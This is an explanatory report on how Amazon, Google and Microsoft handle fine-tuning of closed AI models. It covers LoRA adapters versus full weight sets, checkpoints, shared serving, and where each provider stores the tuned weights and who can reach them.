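# Who holds the weights of fine-tuned closed models on Amazon Bedrock, Vertex AI and Azure

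## Fine-tuning a model the customer cannot download

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained AI model on a smaller set of examples for one task, such as sorting an insurer's mail or writing in a company's house style. The large cloud providers sell it as a service. Amazon offers it through Bedrock, its platform for renting AI models. Google offers it through Vertex AI, which its 2026 documentation calls Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, and Microsoft through Azure, where the service is now called Microsoft Foundry. On all three, companies have been able to fine-tune models that the makers do not release. The customer supplies the examples, pays for the training and uses the fine-tuned model, but never receives a copy of it.

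A language model computes its output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its weights are the learned numbers used in those calculations, and a large model has billions of them. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without asking its maker. Some companies publish their weights, as Meta does with Llama. The maker of a closed model keeps the weights and lets customers send text to a service that sends text back. One company can make both kinds of model. OpenAI, for example, has published the weights of gpt-oss-20b but not those of GPT-4.1.

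Fine-tuning changes the weights. Google Cloud describes the most common kind, supervised fine-tuning, as adjusting them to shrink the gap between the model's predictions and the labels, the correct answers that come with the examples. At each step the software runs a few examples through the model, measures the error, works out which small change to each adjustable weight would have reduced it, and makes that change. After many steps the result is

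$$W_{\text{tuned}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W$$

where $W_{\text{base}}$ is the maker's model and $\Delta W$ is everything the customer's examples did to it. A service can keep $\Delta W$ on its own, as a small set of extra weights called an adapter, or it can keep a complete new set. Either way the thing in storage owes something to two companies, and a third may own the disk.

Customers usually fine-tune to cut costs. A small model tuned for one task can replace a large one, and its prompts can be shorter because they no longer need to include examples. Microsoft AI, Microsoft's model-making arm, has published a testimonial from a customer that tuned the MAI Code 2 Flash model on its own past fixes for violations of MISRA, a set of coding rules for safety-critical software. The customer reports that, in cases where fixes from the frontier models it runs in production had needed human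 rework, the tuned model produced a ready-to-merge fix 44% of the time at less than a tenth of the cost. A testimonial on the seller's own site is weak evidence, and the figure covers only cases where the frontier models had fallen short, but it shows why a customer might prefer a tuned small model to an untuned large one.

### One job from start to end

Suppose the insurer wants a model that reads an email and answers with one of forty internal claim codes. Its staff write a text file of examples, one per line, each pairing an email with the right code. Google asks for at least 100 to 500 examples for good results. Microsoft requires only ten to run a job, according to its *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, but says ten will hardly change the model's answers and suggests starting with 50 good ones.

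The insurer uploads the file to the platform's storage and fills in a short form. The form described in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* has fields for a base model, a region, the number of epochs (complete passes through the examples) and an adapter size, which sets how many weights training can adjust. Google recommends leaving the training settings at their defaults for a first job.

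Training runs on the provider's machines. On Azure it takes minutes to hours, sometimes after waiting in a queue. The insurer can monitor the error during training and cancel the job if it doesn't fall. Azure saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model at that point, at the end of each epoch, and the three most recent are available when the job finishes. Google also saves intermediate checkpoints unless the customer asks for only the last one.

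When tuning finishes, Google returns two names. In its example output, one identifies the tuned model by project number, location and model number, and the other identifies an endpoint, the address to which the insurer's software sends its emails. Each checkpoint can have its own endpoint. Azure returns an identifier that starts with the base model's name, such as gpt-4.1-mini-2025-04-14, and ends in a long string. The insurer must then deploy the model, which means having Microsoft load it and keep it ready under a name the insurer picks. Microsoft generally charges by the hour for a deployed model and nothing for storing one that isn't deployed. Once the model is deployed, the insurer's software uses the chosen name in place of the standard model's name. Neither procedure gives the insurer a file of weights.

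Amazon gives customers more control over training. *Customizing Amazon Nova models on SageMaker AI*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes three ways to tune Nova, Amazon's own family of models. Bedrock is the simplest. SageMaker, Amazon's platform for machine-learning engineers, offers managed training jobs with more settings, and its HyperPod service has customers create and manage the training cluster themselves. A Nova training job writes its output to a storage bucket that Amazon owns, so even an engineer who has chosen every setting receives only a reference to weights in Amazon's account.

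### Who made the model and who runs it

The model maker, the cloud provider and the customer all have a stake in the tuned weights. With Nova on Amazon and Gemini on Google, the model maker is also the cloud provider. The tuned weights then stay with the company that already holds the base model, and custody is a matter between that company and its customer.

OpenAI's models on Azure are a different case, because Microsoft runs the fine-tuning and stores the resulting weights, which are derived from OpenAI's work. The number of fine-tuned models it holds depends on how many jobs its customers run. Anthropic was in the same position with Amazon while Bedrock customers could fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024. Microsoft has recently become both developer and host for some models. The Decoder reported in June 2026 that developers could fine-tune Microsoft's own MAI models through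 Foundry, the same platform on which they tune OpenAI's.

A model maker's business depends on keeping its weights secret. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying and train away its safeguards. A maker that lets another company host its model has already accepted some of that risk, and each fine-tuning job produces new weights to protect. How much these reveal about the original model depends on whether they are an adapter or a complete set.

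The customer's worry is mostly about $\Delta W$. It was learned from the insurer's emails, and models sometimes memorise fragments of their training text, so leaking the tuned weights could expose claims correspondence. The customer also depends on whoever holds the weights for as long as it uses them. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer running a production service on tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro asked for a timeline. The base model was due to shut down on 17 June 2026, and no Gemini 3 model was yet open to tuning. With a copy of the weights, that customer could have kept running the tuned model after the shutdown.

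The provider must keep the maker's model and the customer's data secret. Both obligations depend on storage, keys and staff access that the provider controls, so a theft from its systems could bring claims from the maker or the customer. Neither can easily inspect these arrangements, so much of what is known about them comes from the providers' own documentation.

### What customers can tune in late 2026

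The menu changed a good deal during 2026, and for models that come from an outside maker it mostly shrank.

Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced the service in July 2024, and AWSInsider's *Amazon Bedrock Users Can Now Tailor Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku Model* (2024) placed the preview in Amazon's Oregon region. When the service became generally available that November, AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) called Bedrock the only fully managed service for tuning Claude models. Tuning ended as the model went through the ordinary retirement schedule. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* states that customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs on a model once it has "Legacy" status, which Claude 3 Haiku received in Oregon on 10 March 2026. The model reached end of life there on 10 September, after which requests fail unless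 the customer has a private arrangement with Anthropic. The last regions on AWS's list were due to follow in November. There seems to be no public announcement of a tunable successor, so Claude tuning on Bedrock is probably over for now.

OpenAI is closing its own fine-tuning service. In *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer quoted a company email about "winding down the fine-tuning API and platform". Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to begin since 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days have been unable to start new jobs since 2 July. From 6 January 2027, nobody will be able to start new jobs. OpenAI will remove GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with their tuned versions, from its standard service on 14 January 2027.

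Under Microsoft's June 2026 schedule, customers can fine-tune GPT-4.1 until at least 14 April 2027 and run tuned versions until 14 October 2027. If those dates hold, Azure will serve tuned GPT-4.1 models for nine months after OpenAI switches off its own. The dates may change, because Microsoft published them before OpenAI gave notice in October 2026 that it would retire GPT-4.1.

*Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, gave new customers until 31 March 2026 to sign up for fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. It also extended training for existing customers, whose number it put in the hundreds. The extension runs to "no earlier than" 31 September, a date that does not exist, so training on these models may or may not have stopped by now. Customers can run their tuned versions until 31 March 2027.

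In May 2026 Microsoft moved tuning of GPT-5 from private preview to what it calls gated general availability, which presumably means that customers still need approval. Tuning for its own MAI models is at an earlier stage. On 2 June Microsoft (2026) put Frontier Tuning, a service for training models and agents on a company's own data and workflows, into private preview and promised Foundry support later.

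Google's list of tunable models has been growing again. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record general availability of tuning for three Gemini 3 models on 19 October 2026 and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. All four are Flash or Flash-Lite models, the faster and cheaper lines in the family. In December 2025 the list still included Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The methods in the table differ in what they learn from. Supervised fine-tuning uses inputs with correct outputs, like the insurer's emails. Direct preference optimization uses pairs of answers with the better one marked, and Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* describes a similar method. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model makes attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For its Nova models, Amazon also offers continued pre-training on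 a company's unlabelled documents, and distillation, in which a larger model's answers train a smaller one (AWS, *Announcing Amazon Nova customization in Amazon SageMaker AI*, July 2025).

| Platform | Closed model (maker) | Methods | Status and date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock and SageMaker | Nova Micro, Lite and Pro (Amazon) | Supervised, preference, reinforcement, continued pre-training, distillation | Open, July 2025 (AWS); not on the list of retiring models, November 2026 (AWS) |
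| Amazon SageMaker | Nova 2.0 models (Amazon) | Supervised and reinforcement | Open, August 2026 (AWS) |
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | Training on the customer's examples | Closed to new jobs in Oregon since 10 March 2026 (AWS) |
| Vertex AI | Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | Supervised | Open, 20 November 2026 (Google Cloud) |
| Vertex AI | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | Supervised | Open, 19 October 2026 (Google Cloud) |
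| Azure | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano (OpenAI) | Supervised, preference | Open, May 2026 (Microsoft) |
| Azure | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Supervised, preference | Existing customers, until at least the end of September 2026 (davevoutila) |
| Azure | GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | Supervised | Same terms as GPT-4o (davevoutila) |
| Azure | o4-mini (OpenAI) | Reinforcement | Open, May 2026 (Microsoft) |
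| Azure | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Reinforcement | Gated, May 2026 (Microsoft) |
| Microsoft Frontier Tuning | MAI models (Microsoft) | Reinforcement | Private preview, June 2026 (Microsoft) |

The Azure rows rest on the oldest 2026 evidence, and Microsoft may have added or dropped models since the spring.

None of the models open to tuning is a current flagship from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Google released four Gemini 4 models for general use between 13 October and 18 November 2026, and did not mention tuning in its long notes on what each can do. It could add tuning later, since the Gemini 3 models also lacked it for a while. GPT-5 is the newest OpenAI model in the table, and OpenAI itself retires it on 11 December 2026 in favour of a GPT-6 model. The tuned weights in the providers' storage therefore come mostly from small models or from models a generation behind. Nova is the most likely exception,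 because AWS opens the Nova 2.0 generation to tuning as a group and allows the deepest changes to it.

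## What a job produces and how it is run: adapters and complete sets of weights

When the insurer's job finishes, the provider may hold a small adapter, a complete copy of the model, or both. An adapter works only with the base model, but a hundred customers with their own adapters can share a single base model run by the provider. A complete copy runs by itself and includes all the weights the maker wants to keep secret. What a job produces depends largely on the training method, and the three providers differ in how much they have published about this.

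### Low-rank adaptation

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. To answer an email, the model turns the text into lists of numbers and multiplies them by one matrix after another. Take a single matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. Ordinary training can change any of its $m \times n$ entries. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, freezes $W$ and trains two thin matrices alongside it: $B$, with $m$ rows and only $r$ columns, and $A$, with $r$ rows and $n$ columns. The tuned matrix is

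$$W_{\text{tuned}} = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

The product $BA$ has the same shape as $W$, so the second term can serve as $\Delta W$, the change from training on the customer's examples. The number $r$ is the rank, and the constant $\alpha$ scales the whole change. The multiplier is 1 when $\alpha$ equals $r$, and doubling $\alpha$ doubles the effect of the same $A$ and $B$.

A tiny case shows where the saving comes from. Let $m = n = 3$ and $r = 1$, with $B$ a column holding 1, 2 and 0, and $A$ a row holding 0.5, 0 and 1. Then

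$$BA = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Six stored numbers have produced nine entries, but every row of the result is a multiple of the one row in $A$. At rank 16, every row of the change is a mixture of the same 16 rows, however large the matrix is. LoRA therefore assumes that adapting a trained model to a new task takes only a few independent directions of change. That assumption seems safe for sorting mail into forty claim codes.

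In general the job stores $r(m+n)$ new numbers in place of $mn$. With $m = n = 4{,}096$ and $r = 16$, that is $16 \times 8{,}192 = 131{,}072$ numbers, or 0.78% of the $16{,}777{,}216$ in the full matrix. At two bytes per number, a common format, the adapter for this matrix takes 256 kilobytes and the matrix itself takes 32 megabytes. An adapter can skip some of a model's matrices, so its share of the whole model may be lower still. *Multi-LoRA deployment*, from the developers of Ray, an open-source system for running AI software across many machines, gives the typical size of an adapter as under 1% of the base model's.

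An adapter's size is proportional to its rank. For the same matrix, a rank-1 adapter holds 0.05% as many numbers as the matrix, and a rank-32 adapter holds 1.56%. An adapter would be as large as the matrix only at rank 2,048.

### Full-rank fine-tuning and Amazon's blending step

Full-rank fine-tuning can change every weight, so it produces a complete new set as large as the base model. Storing only the difference, $\Delta W$, would save little space because it has as many entries as the original weights $W$. A model with 20 billion weights at two bytes each takes 40 gigabytes, and so does each full-rank version of it. An adapter with 1% as many weights would take 400 megabytes.

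The extra freedom of full fine-tuning matters mostly when there is a lot of data. AWS recommends full fine-tuning of its Nova models to customers with tens of thousands of training records and presents adapters as the faster and cheaper choice. Full fine-tuning can also damage the model more. A model trained heavily on insurance mail can get worse at arithmetic or summarising, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

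Amazon's remedy is to blend the tuned weights with the older ones. In supervised fine-tuning of Nova, according to AWS's *Model Merge*, the customer can set a number between 0 and 1, here $\lambda$, and the service computes

$$W_{\text{final}} = (1-\lambda)\,W_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,W_{\text{tuned}} = W_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\Delta W$$

The right-hand form, a rearrangement, shows that $\lambda$ only shrinks the customer's change, so at $\lambda = 0.3$ the final model keeps 30% of it. For LoRA, Amazon multiplies both $A$ and $B$ by $\sqrt{\lambda}\sqrt{\alpha/r}$, which puts the same factor $\lambda$ in front of the usual formula. The default $\lambda$ is 1, which means no blending. AWS suggests 0.7 to 0.9 if general skills have suffered and 0.3 to 0.7 when a customer trains in several rounds.

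None of this changes the form of the output. A full-rank result at $\lambda = 0.1$ is still a complete set of weights, even though it is nine-tenths base model.

### The form each provider uses

Amazon is the only one of the three that clearly offers both adapters and complete sets of weights for a closed model. For supervised fine-tuning, AWS lists LoRA and full-rank training for every Nova model. For reinforcement fine-tuning, it lists both only for Nova Lite 2.0. It lists no LoRA option for continued pre-training, where the final checkpoint is the finished model.

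AWS states in its merging guide that a LoRA job leaves both an adapter and a complete merged model. To make the merged model, the service adds a scaled $BA$ to the base weights. AWS uses the word "merge" both for this step and for the blending described above, so readers can wrongly conclude that the complete copy is optional. The default setting does no blending, but the formula for the merged model still gives a full set of weights. The guide covers the SageMaker training route, and AWS does not appear to have published whether a LoRA job run entirely inside Bedrock also leaves both.

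Nova customers can also train in rounds, for instance on example answers first and then on scored attempts. AWS's *Iterative Training* requires them to keep to one form throughout. A job that starts from a LoRA checkpoint must use LoRA, a job that starts from a full-rank checkpoint must be full-rank, and a mismatch stops with an error. AWS gives no reason, but the arithmetic suggests one. As long as every round is LoRA, the original Nova model stays frozen and the total change is a sum of small products:

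$$\Delta W = B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + \dots$$

with the scaling already inside each $A$ and $B$. Amazon combines these into one set of adapters for the original model. After a full-rank round there would be no small set of numbers that leads back to the original, and the customer's model could no longer share a base with anyone else's.

The combined adapter can be larger than a single one. Two rank-16 adapters stack into a rank-32 adapter that represents their sum exactly, so if Amazon stores the sum uncompressed, each round adds another 131,072 numbers for the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. AWS suggests planning for three to five rounds, and five would bring the adapter to only 3.9% of the matrix's size.

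Microsoft states in its fine-tuning guide, "We use low-rank adaptation (LoRA)". It describes the method loosely, as approximating "the original high-rank matrix with a lower-rank one", whereas LoRA as normally practised leaves the original matrix alone and limits only the rank of the change. The guide covers OpenAI's models along with open ones such as Llama, but it gives neither the rank nor the choice of matrices. Its description applies to supervised training, so it doesn't establish whether reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini and GPT-5 also uses LoRA, though it may well. Amazon saves a merged copy next to each adapter, but Microsoft doesn't state whether it does the same.

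The evidence for Gemini is indirect. Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, the technical reference for tuning jobs, lists adapter sizes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. According to Google Cloud's *Tuning API* guide, which lists fewer sizes, a larger adapter has more trainable parameters, can handle more complex tasks, and needs more data and time. Raising the LoRA rank has the same effects, and the listed sizes are typical LoRA ranks, so adapter size is very probably the rank. If it is, an adapter at Google's largest setting would have 1.56% as many parameters as a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, as calculated above. Google has not published the dimensions of Gemini's matrices.

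One entry in the reference leaves some doubt about whether supervised tuning of Gemini produces an adapter. The specification for supervised tuning of Google's own models has a tuning-mode setting with two values, adapter tuning and "Full fine-tuning mode". For distillation, Google limits this setting to open-source models. It states no such limit for supervised tuning, but it also doesn't say that Gemini accepts the full mode. Interfaces often include options that work for only some models, and the rest of Google's tuning documentation for Gemini focuses on adapters, so an adapter is still the more likely result.

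### Checkpoints

One training job can leave several versions of the tuned model, because the services save checkpoints during training. Checkpoints are useful when training goes on too long. If the insurer trains for five epochs and the model starts memorising the examples in the fourth, the checkpoint saved after the third will probably do better on new mail.

On Azure, the insurer could deploy only the last three of that job's five checkpoints, and Microsoft does not state what happens to the first two. It calls each checkpoint a fully functional version of the model, which customers can deploy or use as the starting point of another job. We cannot tell from this description whether the stored file is a complete set of weights, because an adapter that Microsoft's software pairs with its base model would look the same from outside. Pausing a job on one of OpenAI's models produces another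 checkpoint, which the customer can deploy after Microsoft runs safety evaluations on it.

Google's platform keeps intermediate checkpoints by default. The sample output in its tuning guide shows a two-epoch job with checkpoints at steps 10 and 20, each with an endpoint. Google also returns the second checkpoint's endpoint as the endpoint of the tuned model. In reinforcement tuning, the customer can set the number of steps between checkpoints, and the default is one checkpoint per epoch. A 200-step run with a checkpoint every 10 steps would save 20 versions of the model.

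Amazon has published less about how many versions of a model a job saves. A finished Nova job writes a manifest file containing the storage path of the trained model. The manifest in AWS's example lists only one path, which ends in a step number. It is unclear whether the service also keeps versions from earlier steps of the same job. Training in rounds does add stored versions, because each round is a separate job that saves its own result. AWS advises customers to delete the older versions after checking the newer ones.

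### Merging an adapter or sharing the base model

One of the two ways to run an adapter is to merge it into the base model beforehand. The provider computes $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ for every affected matrix and saves the results. The merged model has the same size and shape as the base model and needs no special software. NVIDIA supplies a tool for this step and recommends it in *convert/merge_lora* to anyone who needs a standalone checkpoint. The drawback is memory use, since a provider that merges fifty customers' adapters has fifty complete models to load.

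The alternative is to load the base model once and apply the adapter while answering. For an input $x$, the software computes

$$y = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B(Ax)$$

The server multiplies $x$ by $A$ first, which gives a list of $r$ numbers, and then by $B$, so it never stores the product $BA$ as a full matrix. This adds $r(m+n)$ multiplications to the original $mn$, again 0.78% in the worked case. Fifty such adapters take 39% of the memory of the one matrix they modify, while fifty merged copies take fifty times its memory.

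Sharing a base model also makes better use of AI chips, which are most efficient when they process requests in batches. If the insurer and a bank each have a merged model, their requests need different matrices and cannot share a batch. With a shared base model, the software computes $Wx$ for both companies' requests together and then adds each company's correction.

Two systems from 2023 showed that one base model can serve many adapters at scale. Lequn Chen and colleagues built Punica, which batches requests for different adapters over one copy of the base model. On a GPU cluster of fixed size, they measured 12 times the throughput of existing serving systems, while adding 2 milliseconds per token (a word or piece of a word). Ying Sheng and colleagues built S-LoRA, which keeps all adapters in main memory and moves to the GPU only those that current requests need. They reported up to four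 times the throughput of existing libraries and served 2,000 adapters at once. Both teams measured their own systems, using open models, against software that was not designed for many adapters. The multiples are a poor guide to the gap today, but it is still true that one base model can serve a very large number of tuned versions.

The cloud providers now sell the technique. In 2024 Amazon began offering customers a single endpoint for hundreds of LoRA adapters, and it claims to load the right one within milliseconds of a request (*Amazon SageMaker launches Multi-Adapter Model Inference*). In February 2026, *Efficiently serve dozens of fine-tuned models with vLLM on Amazon SageMaker AI* (Maddix Robinson, Saupe and colleagues) described an extension to mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only some of their parts. The AWS team worked with the developers of vLLM,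 a widely used open-source serving engine. Their stated motive was the cost of idle GPUs when no single tuned model gets enough traffic to fill one. The work is good evidence that Amazon can build shared serving, but because it covers open models such as gpt-oss and Qwen, it is weaker evidence about how Amazon runs its own closed models.

Microsoft has come closer to confirming shared serving for a closed model. In *Exciting Enhancements in Azure OpenAI Service*, a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, AleRico (2024) announced a new way to deploy tuned versions of OpenAI's models and promised "multi-LoRA endpoints for a base model" in several regions. The phrase describes one base model serving many adapters. Before then, according to the post, customers often had to copy their tuned models from region to region.

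### Paying by use and reserving capacity

The commercial terms of a deployment give some clue to how the model is run. Amazon started on-demand deployment of custom Nova models on 16 July 2025 (AWS, *Announcing on-demand deployment for custom Amazon Nova models in Amazon Bedrock*, 2025). Customers pay only for use and reserve no computing capacity. A provider could hardly offer small customers those terms if each model occupied its own GPUs all day.

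Amazon almost certainly applies Nova adapters at request time for on-demand inference, where customers pay by use. On-demand inference works only with parameter-efficient training such as LoRA, according to AWS's *Customize Amazon Nova in Amazon SageMaker AI* (2025), and it uses the adapters, according to the merging guide. An AWS article on turning questions into database queries, reposted by HKU SPACE as *Cost-efficient custom text-to-SQL using Amazon Nova Micro and Amazon Bedrock on-demand inference*, reports an "additional inference time overhead of applying LoRA adapters", which a merged model would not have. It found the delay acceptable for interactive use. Amazon has not published how many customers share one loaded base model.

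Only models customized on or after the launch date qualify for on-demand deployment. AWS did not say why. Earlier jobs may not have saved their adapters in a form the shared service could load, but a business decision would explain the cut-off equally well.

Full-rank Nova models need dedicated capacity, because no shared base model matches them. On Bedrock they run on Provisioned Throughput, which customers reserve and pay for whether or not requests arrive. Since February 2026 customers have also been able to run them on SageMaker, on machines rented by the hour. According to AWS's *Announcing Amazon SageMaker Inference for custom Amazon Nova models*, the service provisions the machines, downloads the model files and starts the serving software. AWS's *SageMaker Inference* limits this option to full-rank and LoRA-merged models and directs customers with unmerged adapters to Bedrock. Each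 SageMaker endpoint for these models therefore holds at least one complete copy of the model in memory, and automatic scaling adds more copies when it adds machines.

On some of the smaller machines, SageMaker by default reduces Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite weights to eight bits each so that they fit, a step called quantization. The model loaded on the GPU is then complete but slightly less precise than the stored copy.

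Amazon has published much less about Claude 3 Haiku. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a personal blog post for people studying for an AWS exam, lists the Bedrock models that customers can run on demand after tuning: four Nova models and Llama 3.3 70B. Every other tunable model, which would include Claude 3 Haiku, needs reserved capacity. Bedrock could load a base model and one adapter onto reserved machines, so this requirement doesn't prove that a tuned model is a complete copy. It is therefore not publicly known whether a tuned Claude was an adapter or a full set of weights.

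| Service and deployment | Terms | What probably runs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, on demand (Nova with LoRA) | Pay by use | Shared base model plus adapter | Adapter use stated by AWS; sharing inferred |
| Bedrock, Provisioned Throughput (Nova, full-rank) | Reserved capacity | Complete copy | Follows from the training method |
| Bedrock, Provisioned Throughput (Claude 3 Haiku) | Reserved capacity | Unknown | No published account |
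| SageMaker endpoint (Nova, full-rank or merged) | Machines by the hour | Complete copy | Stated by AWS |
| Azure, Global Standard | Hourly hosting fee plus use | Shared base model plus adapter | Announced by AleRico in 2024 |
| Azure, Standard | Hourly hosting fee plus use | Probably the same | Inferred from pricing |
| Azure, Developer | Use only, no hourly fee | Probably the same | Inferred from pricing |
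| Azure, Provisioned Throughput | Reserved capacity | Unknown | No published account |
| Vertex AI endpoint (Gemini) | An endpoint for each checkpoint | Probably shared base model plus adapter | Inferred from adapter sizes and endpoints |

Azure's pricing suggests that it hosts tuned models as adapters. In 2024 Microsoft set one hosting price, $1.70 an hour, for tuned versions of Babbage-002, Davinci-002 and two variants of GPT-3.5 Turbo, explaining that it hosts deployed models continuously and does not load them on demand. If each deployment had been a complete copy on its own GPUs, the cost should have risen with the size of the model. A flat fee makes more sense if Microsoft was keeping a small adapter next to a base model that it was running anyway. The Developer option, which is for evaluating candidate models and has no hourly fee, is also consistent with this. But prices are not conclusive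 evidence, because a provider can sell below cost to attract customers.

It is harder to tell how Azure runs tuned models under its reserved option. They draw on the same regional quota of provisioned capacity as base models, so a customer with quota for plain GPT-4.1 can use it for a tuned version. The quota only measures capacity, and Microsoft could supply it with either a merged copy or an adapter.

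The strongest hint that tuned Gemini models share a base model in memory is that each checkpoint gets its own endpoint by default. If every endpoint kept a complete copy of Gemini in memory, a customer who tuned for ten epochs would tie up ten copies before sending a request, and Google would have little reason to make that the default. Google could instead load a merged model only when a request arrives, but reading tens or hundreds of gigabytes into memory would delay the first response. Sharing the base model is the simpler explanation, though Google does not appear to have confirmed it.

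## Where each platform keeps the tuned weights and who can reach them

A deployed model runs in the memory of the provider's machines, but its weights are also stored as files in an Amazon account or its nearest equivalent, an Azure subscription or a Google Cloud project. Whoever administers the account decides who may read, change or use what is in it. A company that keeps its payroll in the cloud owns the account and decides what access the provider's software has. For the tuned weights of a closed model, however, Amazon owns the storage and gives the customer permission to use what is inside. Google published a similar design in 2023. Microsoft's arrangement is harder to classify because the company describes the storage as part of the customer's own part of Azure.

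### Amazon Bedrock

According to AWS's *Data protection*, Bedrock runs each model maker's models in a "Model Deployment Account", with one account per maker in each region where Bedrock operates. The Bedrock service team owns and operates these accounts, and the makers have no access to them. When a maker delivers a model, Bedrock copies the maker's software for inference (answering requests) and training into the account. AWS calls this a deep copy, meaning a full duplicate, so the model should be able to run without any connection to the maker's systems.

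AWS gives this as the reason makers cannot see Bedrock's logs or the text customers send and receive. The passage does not mention tuned weights, but it mentions training software, which suggests that tuning jobs run inside the maker's deployment account.

Bedrock stores the tuned model in an S3 bucket that belongs to AWS, according to *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization*, an AWS guide for security engineers. S3 is Amazon's file-storage service. The customer keeps its training and validation examples in its own S3 bucket, and Bedrock reads them from there. When the job finishes, Bedrock writes the training metrics to a bucket the customer has chosen.

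The guide makes this less clear in a passage on network settings, where AWS refers to customer buckets that "will store the model artifacts". AWS probably means the metrics, because the permissions it tells customers to grant cover only the examples and an output location. The guide must also predate on-demand deployment, which began in July 2025, because it still tells customers to buy reserved capacity for any custom model.

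AWS does not say which account owns the bucket. If it is the maker's deployment account, one break-in could expose the base model and every tuned version of it in that region. Keeping tuned models in a separate account would limit the damage, at least for those stored as adapters, which are of little use without the base model.

Customers can also run a Bedrock tuning job through a private network with no route to the internet. This protects the training examples on their way to the job but doesn't change where the weights are stored.

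### Escrow buckets for Nova

Amazon is more open about storage when customers tune its Nova models through SageMaker. AWS explains in its guide to iterative training that because the Nova weights are proprietary, SageMaker saves the results in "escrow" buckets in AWS-managed accounts and does not copy them to the customer's account. In law, escrow means that a neutral third party holds something and hands it over once agreed conditions are met. Here, Amazon made the base model, and AWS names no condition that would release the files to the customer.

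The customer can see the S3 address of the tuned weights. It begins with "customer-escrow", followed by the customer's account number, an abbreviation that probably stands for SageMaker training job, and a unique identifier. The job name and a step number come next. The account number in the bucket's name suggests that each customer has at least one bucket to itself. SageMaker creates the bucket when the customer runs its first training job, according to AWS's *Import a SageMaker AI-trained Amazon Nova model*. The customer pays the standard S3 rate for the storage, although the bucket isn't in its account.

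Other Amazon services can use the files at this address, so the insurer could give it to an evaluation job, a SageMaker endpoint or the next round of training. To run the model on Bedrock, the insurer would ask Bedrock to create a custom model from the address. Bedrock then checks and imports the files, and the customer manages the result like any model tuned inside Bedrock. The weights move between two Amazon-run stores and never pass through the customer's own storage. AWS doesn't mention removing the escrow files after an import, so Amazon presumably stores two copies of the weights from then on.

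The import works only in Amazon's Northern Virginia region, so a German insurer using this route would have to keep its tuned weights in the United States, wherever it kept the emails. AWS's instructions cover only Nova Micro, Lite and Pro, which suggests that AWS hasn't updated them for the Nova 2.0 models, so the regional limit may also be out of date.

### Azure

To tune an OpenAI model on Azure, a customer first creates a resource, its own instance of the service in a region it selects. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service encryption of data at rest* says the tuned model is kept in Azure Storage in the same region, "logically isolated" by the customer's subscription and API credentials. Logical isolation means software controls who can reach which files. Different customers' files may well share the same physical disks.

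That text appears to date from 2024. Microsoft says in a later account of data handling, last revised in October 2025, that stored data is kept in the customer's own resource and tenant (an organisation's own directory of users and resources on Azure), and promises to keep it in the same geography as that resource. A geography can contain several regions, so this is a looser promise about location than the 2024 one. The sentence is about data stored for features such as fine-tuning, and Microsoft discusses tuned models directly below it, so it probably covers the weights too.

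Azure stores the tuned model in the customer's tenant as a resource that the customer can deploy, call or delete. The customer doesn't get the weight files. Microsoft runs the disks that hold them and the software that reads them.

Microsoft adds that models and features in preview might not meet all of these conditions. Tuning of its own MAI models was in private preview in June 2026, so its usual statements on storage might not apply to customers in that programme.

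The clearest exception is the Global Standard deployment type. In *Introducing New Fine-tuning Techniques and Capabilities in Azure OpenAI Service*, a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, stevesweetman (2024) told customers that "custom model weights might be stored outside the selected GEO", or geographic area, while the model is answering requests. The post presented the option as cheap and ideal for experiments.

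Microsoft's later account of data handling states that a Global deployment may process prompts in any geography where Microsoft has deployed the model, but that data at rest stays in the geography the customer chose. Both statements can be true if the permanent file stays in that geography and only temporary copies leave it. A machine in Japan needs a copy of the insurer's adapter to apply it, so if Microsoft sends a request there, the weights must go too. A provider could send an adapter of a few hundred megabytes to another continent in seconds. Neither text specifies how long a temporary copy remains after the last request.

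The same applies on a smaller scale to Data Zone deployments, which process prompts anywhere in the United States or anywhere in the European Union, depending on where the customer's resource is. Even with a regional deployment, Microsoft can shift processing between regions of one geography to manage capacity. For a European insurer that chose its region on legal advice, the deployment type therefore matters as much as the region. If the insurer trained and stored its model in Sweden but picked Global Standard for the price, Microsoft could load weights learned from claims correspondence in a country the insurer's lawyers never considered.

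### Google

Google Cloud's *Adaptation of Large Foundation Models* (2023), the fullest and oldest account of Google's storage, describes the design as of 11 July 2023, before Google released Gemini. For each customer project, Vertex AI created a separate "tenant project", which Google ran on the customer's behalf. Virtual machines in the tenant project loaded the base model and the customer's examples, trained an adapter, and saved the checkpoints and final adapter to a bucket reserved for that customer.

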